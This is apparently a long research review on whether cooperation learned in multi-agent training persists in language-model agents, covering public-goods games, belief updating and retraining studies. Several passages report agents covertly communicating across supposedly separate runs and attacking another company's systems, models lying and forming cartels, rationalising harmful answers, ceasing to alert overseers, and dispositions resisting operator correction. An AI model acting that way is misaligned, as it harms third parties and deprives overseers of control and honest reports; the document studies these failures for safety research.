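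In groups made up of a single model, with no manager or communication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed something, Grok 3 did so 16% of the time, and Qwen Plus never did. In mixed groups that could talk and had an elected manager who could punish, agents cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixed group containing Qwen. When both Qwen and Grok were present, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round.

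The free-riders alone could account for the whole decline, without defection spreading through the group. A single agent that never contributes lowers a five-agent group's cooperation rate by 20 percentage points, and two such agents lower it by 40. The other agents seem mostly to have kept contributing at least something, though they may have contributed less, which the cooperation rate wouldn't detect.

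Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. In their best example, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% without a manager. But the mixed group that contained Qwen but not Grok also lost at least 9 points, so the result appears to depend on which other agents are in the group as well as how many of them defect.

In the study's best-known result, Grok's cooperation was 16% in groups that had no manager and could not talk, and 100% in groups that could talk and had a manager who could punish them. In a separate experiment, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%, so punishment can have added only a little. For Qwen, communication alone produced 62% cooperation, and groups with managers ranged from 56% to 76%.

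An experiment closer to the orchard example would let agents cooperate under the threat of punishment, then remove the threat partway through. *PAVE* (2026), which reviews earlier simulations of language-model societies, notes that none of them tested withdrawing enforcement partway through. Until someone runs that experiment, the results of Han and colleagues are better evidence on how quickly agents abandon restraint when it no longer benefits them, even though their role-play had no co-player.

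### How far to trust these games

Results from such games can vary widely between experiments that look identical. Seyedin and colleagues tested groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents twice without a manager or communication. The groups cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in the other. This 40-point difference is larger than many of the effects these studies report.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Liu and colleagues told their agents to aim for long-term reward, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) used prompts to make agents altruistic or selfish at the start of a shared-resource game. With the larger models, the altruistic societies lasted longer. An agent's behaviour in these games may therefore reflect its instructions as much as its training.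 However, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced their prompt with a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

Famous games pose another problem because models have probably read a lot about them. A model that cooperates in an iterated prisoner's dilemma may be repeating the standard advice to play tit-for-tat. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma as long as they could see at least one past round. One of these five, GPT-OSS-120B, almost stopped cooperating in the public goods game when its memory was long. Familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma could explain the difference, but so could the number of players, since the prisoner's dilemma had two and the public goods game had three.

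### Drift that outlasts the conversation

Deleting an agent's context would undo the changes described so far, but not changes to its stored memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* separates changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and finds that the effects of safety training can weaken as an agent accumulates memories. It reports some kind of unintended change even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the ones Han and colleagues tested. But the paper studies safety in general, so it offers little direct evidence on whether stored memories make an agent less cooperative with others.

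The effects of retraining remain even when context and memory are empty. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy in the Trust-and-Split experiments, but retraining can also make models more cooperative. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of play in the public goods game that included written reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. Cooperation also rose in the three games the model had not trained on, including from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

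They chose the examples for their reasoning, not their moves, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may have learned either to think ahead or just to cooperate, and the two would look the same because it played against copies of itself. Pairing it with a partner that always defects would show which it learned. An agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating with that partner, while an unconditional cooperator would keep losing to it, like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot.

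### Cooperation that nobody wanted

In the summer of 2026, the more urgent problem was that agents cooperated when they should not have. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they found ways to communicate and shared what they had learned. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of an Anthropic model also coordinated across runs that were meant to be separate.

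Anderson treats these as failures even though he works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on cooperation. He says OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to assist a coordinating agent, which made them ready to defer to other agents. If so, a cooperative habit from training survived in a setting where the developers did not want it. The reverse happened in the orchard story, where the agents lost a habit the developer would have liked them to keep.

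Evidence of how much the agents influenced each other is still limited. Anderson points out that agents probably found the shared messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged misbehaviour that had begun without them. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that refused fewer requests. The agents adapted to each other's messages within their contexts as they worked, but their readiness to defer would have come from earlier training.

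Changing that training can change how agents cooperate. Anderson reports that Claude models began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained them to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model. Cartel members cooperate with each other in ways that harm their customers, and the agents in the OpenAI incident cooperated in a way that harmed another company. Both groups would have scored high on a test that measured only how often agents cooperated with each other.

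## Whether reinforcement-learning pretraining keeps its value for general agents

The vending-business cartels showed that training affects what agents do soon after release. The forum participant who dismissed such conditioning was talking about a later time, when a general agent has learned a lot about the place where it works. Whether its training still matters by then depends on whether it left the agent with a belief, a preference, a skill or a way of learning, since some of these last longer than others.

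### When cooperation rests on a belief

An agent that cooperates only because it expects punishment is relying on a belief about its co-players that it learned in training. A general agent can test that belief after deployment and revise it if it is wrong, so the training may have little lasting effect. However, training would still set the agent's prior, the belief it starts from, and a strong prior takes a lot of evidence to change.

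Suppose the agent estimates what share of co-players punish defection. Training left it with an estimate m that carries the weight of N observations, as if it had watched N co-players and seen Nm of them punish. If it then sees n co-players in a row let a defection pass, its new estimate is

Nm / (N + n).

With the payoffs used so far, the agent should cooperate as long as this estimate is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. If the estimate starts at 0.8 with a weight of 10, five contrary cases lower it to 8/15, or about 0.53, and the agent defects. With a weight of 100, the agent defects after 45 contrary cases. For any weight N, the number needed is a little over 0.44N, so more training of this kind delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

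Real evidence would be more mixed. If 40% of the new co-players punish, the estimate crosses the threshold after about 16 observations with the lighter prior and 158 with the heavier one. If 60% punish, the estimate settles at 0.6 and the agent keeps cooperating. In the long run the estimate depends on the new co-players, and the prior affects only how long the change takes. But even a light prior could last for years among agents that nearly all cooperate, because defections are rare.

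A training run can contain millions of games, which suggests a very large N. But a general agent has good reason not to count them all, because it can consider whether its new environment resembles the one it trained in. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the two environments are alike, and certain that 80% of co-players punish defection if they are. If they aren't, it considers every share of punishers equally likely. After three co-players leave a defection unpunished, the agent estimates a probability of 0.66 that the next one will punish. After a fourth, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the agent defects. If it had been only 90% sure that the environments were alike, it would have defected after two unpunished defections.

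An agent that understands distributional shift can therefore disregard any amount of training experience after a few surprises. This supports the forum participant's view, and it applies most to agents that are good at noticing when their situation has changed. But the same flexibility would also lead the first agent to cooperate again if the fifth co-player punished, because its estimate would jump back to 0.69.

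### A preference for cooperating

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Richard Ngo, who writes about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests that fine-tuning on real-world tasks may not override dangerous motivations that an agent acquired during long multi-agent training. He doesn't vouch for all eight claims as stated. He is warning that competition between agents could teach deception or a desire for power. But if a desire for power can outlast later training, a liking for cooperation might too.

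Ngo gives the example of an agent that learned to amass resources and then trains as a chief executive. It could give up its old goal, or it could work out that obedience is, for now, the best way to amass resources. The second option takes only one extra inference and would change the agent's behaviour but not its motivation. Using similar reasoning, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that fairly coarse changes to the training environments might keep an agent from acquiring conflict-seeking goals such as spite. These changes would have to come early, before the agent understands its training well enough to behave as its trainers want regardless of its goals.

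Adding an inner reward to the worked example shows what a lasting preference would do. If the agent values each of its own cooperative moves at 2, on top of the game's payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to it, the same as exploiting a cooperator, and no move is worth more. Since both the punisher and the pushover cooperate with an agent that cooperates, cooperation is at least as good as any other plan, whatever the agent believes about its co-player.

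A preference this strong has a cost, as the last column of the table shows. The payoffs there leave out the inner reward.

| Inner reward per cooperative move | Chance of punishment needed for cooperation | With a co-player that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | Defects, earns 1 a round |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | Defects, earns 1 a round |
| 2 | None | Keeps cooperating, earns 0 a round |

With an inner reward of 2, the agent prefers being exploited (0 + 2) to defending itself (1), and its co-player collects 5 a round. An inner reward just below 1 avoids this and still lowers the threshold considerably. A developer might also try to instil a preference that applies only when the co-player cooperated in the previous round. That would protect the agent from constant defectors but not from the extortioner described earlier, which still cooperates in most rounds.

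A fixed preference for cooperation can also become too weak as the agent's abilities grow. If the agent becomes able to take 8 instead of 5 from a co-player that cooperates, an inner reward of 2 no longer makes up the difference, and the threshold returns to about 0.55.

It is hard to tell whether present language models have anything like this preference. One clue is whether they keep cooperating at the end of a game, when an agent that cooperates only for future benefits should stop. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that play near the end suggests some models cooperate strategically while others value cooperation for itself. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more after its co-player defected than after its co-player cooperated. Any co-player that learned this could exploit the model by defecting.

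Some of this apparent preference may be a reaction to words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma when the moves were named Cooperate and Defect. Rescaling the payoffs or changing the framing made no difference. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of both. A preference for cooperating should survive a change of names, so this looks more like a habit, and a new setting could end it before the agent had learned anything about its incentives.

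Results are more favourable in more realistic settings. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five recent models would consider the interests of other AI agents. In one test, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and a second agent could make progress only if the model gave up some of its places. Models sometimes gave up places, and Grok 4.3 did so most readily. In other settings, Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when helping required less sacrifice, as an agent with a limited inner reward would. However, Cassel and colleagues measured only apparent regard, and they note that a model might share resources to achieve some other goal.

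They also found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok showed less. If an agent trains mostly with copies of itself, any preference for cooperating that it learns might apply more strongly to those copies than to a rival developer's agents.

### Skills learned from a shared reward

Training might also leave an agent with skills, such as dividing work or predicting what a partner will do, without a lasting willingness to use them for cooperation. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) lets us look at skills and willingness separately. It describes a language model with 120 billion parameters that was trained to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight more copies as specialists. The copies share files and a message board and have limited time for each task. During training, every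 copy's actions received credit for the group's result, regardless of what that copy had contributed.

The copies learned to cooperate more. The share of groups in which one copy reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%. The trained groups beat a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 points averaged over all 16, although much of that gain came from the extra computation. When Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training into the same arrangement, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of the 16. Ngo expects that copies of an AGI could learn to work together even without practice because they are generally intelligent. These two models couldn't do it from instructions alone, but they are far less capable than the agents he has in mind.

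Zarov and colleagues then tested ten checkpoints, from training step 50 to step 200, in social dilemmas that were not part of training. In a public goods game without punishment, agents at step 50 contributed 49% of what they had. Contributions rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and reached 51% at step 200. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

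In a Stag Hunt that needed six of eight hunters, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff and to doubts about what the others would do, but it did not become more selfish. Such doubts could become self-fulfilling. If each of the other seven hunters independently chose stag 56% of the time, at least five of them would do so in only about a third of rounds, so an agent that knew this would often be right to choose hare.

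The agents improved at working together but became less willing to rely on each other when cooperation depended on trust. One reason may be that the copies shared a reward in training, so none could gain at the group's expense or had to learn when to trust an agent with different interests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a player in a stag hunt has no reason to betray a cooperative partner either. All the checkpoints also come from one training run, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of sharing rewards from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general.

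Another test is relevant to the Center on Long-Term Risk's suggestion. Agents in two rival teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, give them to a pool that benefited everyone, or spend them on harming the other team. They spent 56% on harm at step 50 and about 2% by step 150, but this later rose to between 10% and 12%. Training can evidently change spiteful behaviour a great deal. However, the agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent on harm, or gave them to their own team, and the common pool never received more than 1%.

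### Giving up one's own reward

In the attack on another company's systems described earlier, some OpenAI agents sacrificed their own test scores to try out techniques for the others' benefit. Cassel and colleagues take this account from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR attributed much of the agents' behaviour to a general inclination to help their peers. This sacrifice is strange if reinforcement learning makes agents pursue their own reward. If it instead reflects a disposition carried over from cooperative training, it would be good evidence that such training leaves more than beliefs.

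The forum post *self sacrifice in an ai agent swarm is individually rational* argues that selfish agents could have done the same. In an invented example, ten agents each have a 30% chance of passing a test. If one forfeits its test to try a risky technique, the chance for each of the other nine rises to 60%. Suppose they draw lots to decide which one forfeits. Before the draw, each agent has a 90% chance of being among the nine, so its chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A selfish agent should therefore want to commit to the lottery.

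After the draw, the agent that lost gets nothing if it makes the sacrifice and keeps its 30% chance if it backs out, so reinforcement learning on individual scores would make the sacrifice less common. The sacrifice would raise the group's total from 3 expected passes to 5.4, so training that rewarded every agent for that total would make it more common. An agent could learn to sacrifice from a shared reward, then unlearn it when it continues learning from its own.

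A commenter on the post similarly objected that many forms of reinforcement learning favour policies that choose each act for its own effects, which gives the losing agent no reason to keep a commitment. The post's writer accepted this in an addendum and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious". The same commenter thought that training with common payoffs might build "mental muscles" for cooperation that become active in other settings. Another participant suggested more simply that the agents made the sacrifices because they thought their own answers were already spoiled and had little left to lose. Cassel and colleagues add that agents which regarded the whole swarm as themselves would not have been helping others.

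Zarov and colleagues ran a related test on the model they had trained with a shared reward. In a simulated emergency, a crew of eight is running out of breathable gas, and two must leave, apparently to certain death, so that the other six can live. Each checkpoint played the scenario 30 times. Volunteers came forward at every stage of training, but coordination improved most. At step 50, an average of 0.73 more agents left than necessary, compared with 0.20 at step 200.

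The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves changed less. When the crew drew lots, the agents that lost complied 61% of the time at step 50, 77% at step 170 and 68% at step 200. The difference between 61% and 68% could easily be chance. The lottery failed for the first time at step 200. In 2 of the 30 runs, most of the agents picked declined to go, nobody else volunteered, and the gas ran out with six or seven still aboard.

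This is weak evidence that shared rewards teach sacrifice. The agents were already willing to make the sacrifice at the first checkpoint tested, and 150 more training steps mainly made them do it more efficiently. The death was also fictional, so leaving did not reduce an agent's reward. A more direct experiment would train two sets of agents on the same tasks, one with shared scores and the other with individual scores, then let both choose whether to lower their own scores to help a stranger.

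### What further training removes

Rohin Shah, commenting on an article that promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning, said he could imagine a better way to make AI systems cooperate with each other. Developers could pretrain a large language model and then use human judgments to fine-tune it to be cooperative. Such an agent would have learned to cooperate because people approved, whether or not cooperating benefited it. Learning that cooperation no longer benefits it would not directly remove its reason for cooperating, but later training might.

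In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with other kinds of good behaviour. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm. The training used documents about the rules, examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether each answer followed the constitution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems.

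After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for models with the constitution training. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When training continued to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was 65%. The earlier training slowed the change, much as a stronger prior would have. But the delay was about as long for a model trained without the rule against harm, so it didn't come specifically from learning that rule.

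In 92% of their harmful answers, the models also reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request, rather than openly rejecting them. One argued, for example, that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers. An agent that had learned to value sharing might similarly decide that taking a tolerant neighbour's apples isn't really greed. Giving the rules a deeper justification in the constitution made little difference to how well they held up.

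Some effects of the constitution training survived. After later training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models learned to cheat on those tasks but still cheated less than the original model on a set of simple writing tasks. Earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training for capabilities. In another, a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of training on documents about alignment.

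*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. It did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The researchers then trained both models to give bad medical advice. The model trained on beneficial traits lost less on alignment evaluations and still scored higher. They say finding out why will take more work. The evaluations they describe cover matters such as deception, cheating and health advice, so they don't directly measure how the model would treat a co-player it could exploit.

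A disposition may also fade without any reward for the opposite behaviour. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in scenarios where other agents proposed something harmful. At every checkpoint, it almost always refused to take part. But in a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% at step 50 to 0% from step 186. In another scenario, where a company wanted its engineers to sign a doctored safety report, the share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then recovered to 68% before slipping to 53%. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. Cooperation with outsiders could be lost in the same way if a developer's later training never calls for it.

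*Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes trained alignment as "selectively sticky". Some decisions hold even against a legitimate operator's instructions, and further fine-tuning can make a model either more or less resistant. The strength of the original training therefore doesn't reliably predict how long a particular disposition will last. A lasting disposition may also be a problem when the developer wants to correct it.

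Developers can avoid part of this problem by putting the preference into the reward that the agent continues to learn from. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) did this in three games, including the river-cleaning game Clean Up. Each agent learned from its own experience what various events were worth and used this to estimate how well others were doing. In Clean Up, agents that relied on these estimates produced about as much as agents that could see each other's true rewards. This matters for deployment because a rival's agent is unlikely to disclose its rewards. But the reward that led to cooperation was present throughout learning, so developers would have to keep supplying that reward after deployment.

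### How the agent learns from new experience

Training can also shape how an agent learns. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues, for instance, learned in training to find a best response during play. An agent uses such a learning rule to process new evidence, so the evidence can overturn its beliefs without removing the rule. Only weight updates can change the rule. Whether the rule leads to cooperation still depends on the co-player.

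How much an agent retains when its weights change depends on what it trains on. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners picked up rules of conduct from humans and then entered a sandbox that rewarded only finishing the task. Some networks trained only on their newest observation. At the highest learning rate, their probability of breaking the rules rose from below 0.007 to 0.999. At a tenth of that rate, it still exceeded 0.99 after they had met each situation five times in the sandbox. A network that also kept training on all its earlier experience, a method called replay, broke the rules with a probability of at most 0.0001 both before and after the sandbox.

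The two kinds of network behaved almost equally well when they entered the sandbox, so a test at that point could not have shown which would keep following the rules. But replay also preserves bad behavior. When 2,000 rounds of sandbox training came first, learners with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of learning from humans. The sandbox supplied about 9% of their total experience, so they may have been reproducing the mix of behavior they were trained on.

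This suggests that a developer who updates its agents after release could mix old cooperative games into every update. Doing so would probably help most against forgetting. But a general agent that reasons about its situation could remember all of those games perfectly and still conclude that its current co-players are different from the ones in training.

### Training together after deployment

Clifton proposes that overseers coordinate joint training after deployment, which would give agents new cooperative experience instead of replaying the old. In the belief calculation, joint training adds meetings with co-players that punish. Suppose an agent gives every meeting equal weight and meets only tolerant co-players outside joint training. To keep its estimate of the share of punishers at five ninths, it would need to meet five punishers in joint training for every four tolerant co-players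 elsewhere.

An agent that could distinguish joint training from ordinary work would have little reason to give them equal weight when deciding how to act at work. If it were punished in a simulator, it would mostly learn what happens in simulators. Joint training would be better evidence of what happens at work if the agent later met the same partners there and they behaved the same way in both places.

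Kokotajlo doubted that rivals would agree to this, and the risk of extortion gives them another reason to refuse. If a developer lent out a frozen copy of its agent, that copy would be in the same position as the frozen agent that Weis and colleagues tested. Both sides would have to let their agents update, and each would need a way to check that the other wasn't continuing the training in private.

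Another of Clifton's proposals, summarised by Shah, requires less of the developers because it needs a common procedure but no shared simulator. In collaborative game specification, two agents first talk until they agree on a description of the game they are playing, then play an equilibrium of that game. Each has an incentive to describe the game in its own favour, so each must refuse to continue if the other's description differs too much from its own. This would suit agents whose main problem is that they see the situation differently. It would help the tolerant picker in the orchard less, because the other agent would still gain by taking all the apples if it later discovered that breaking the agreement had no consequences.
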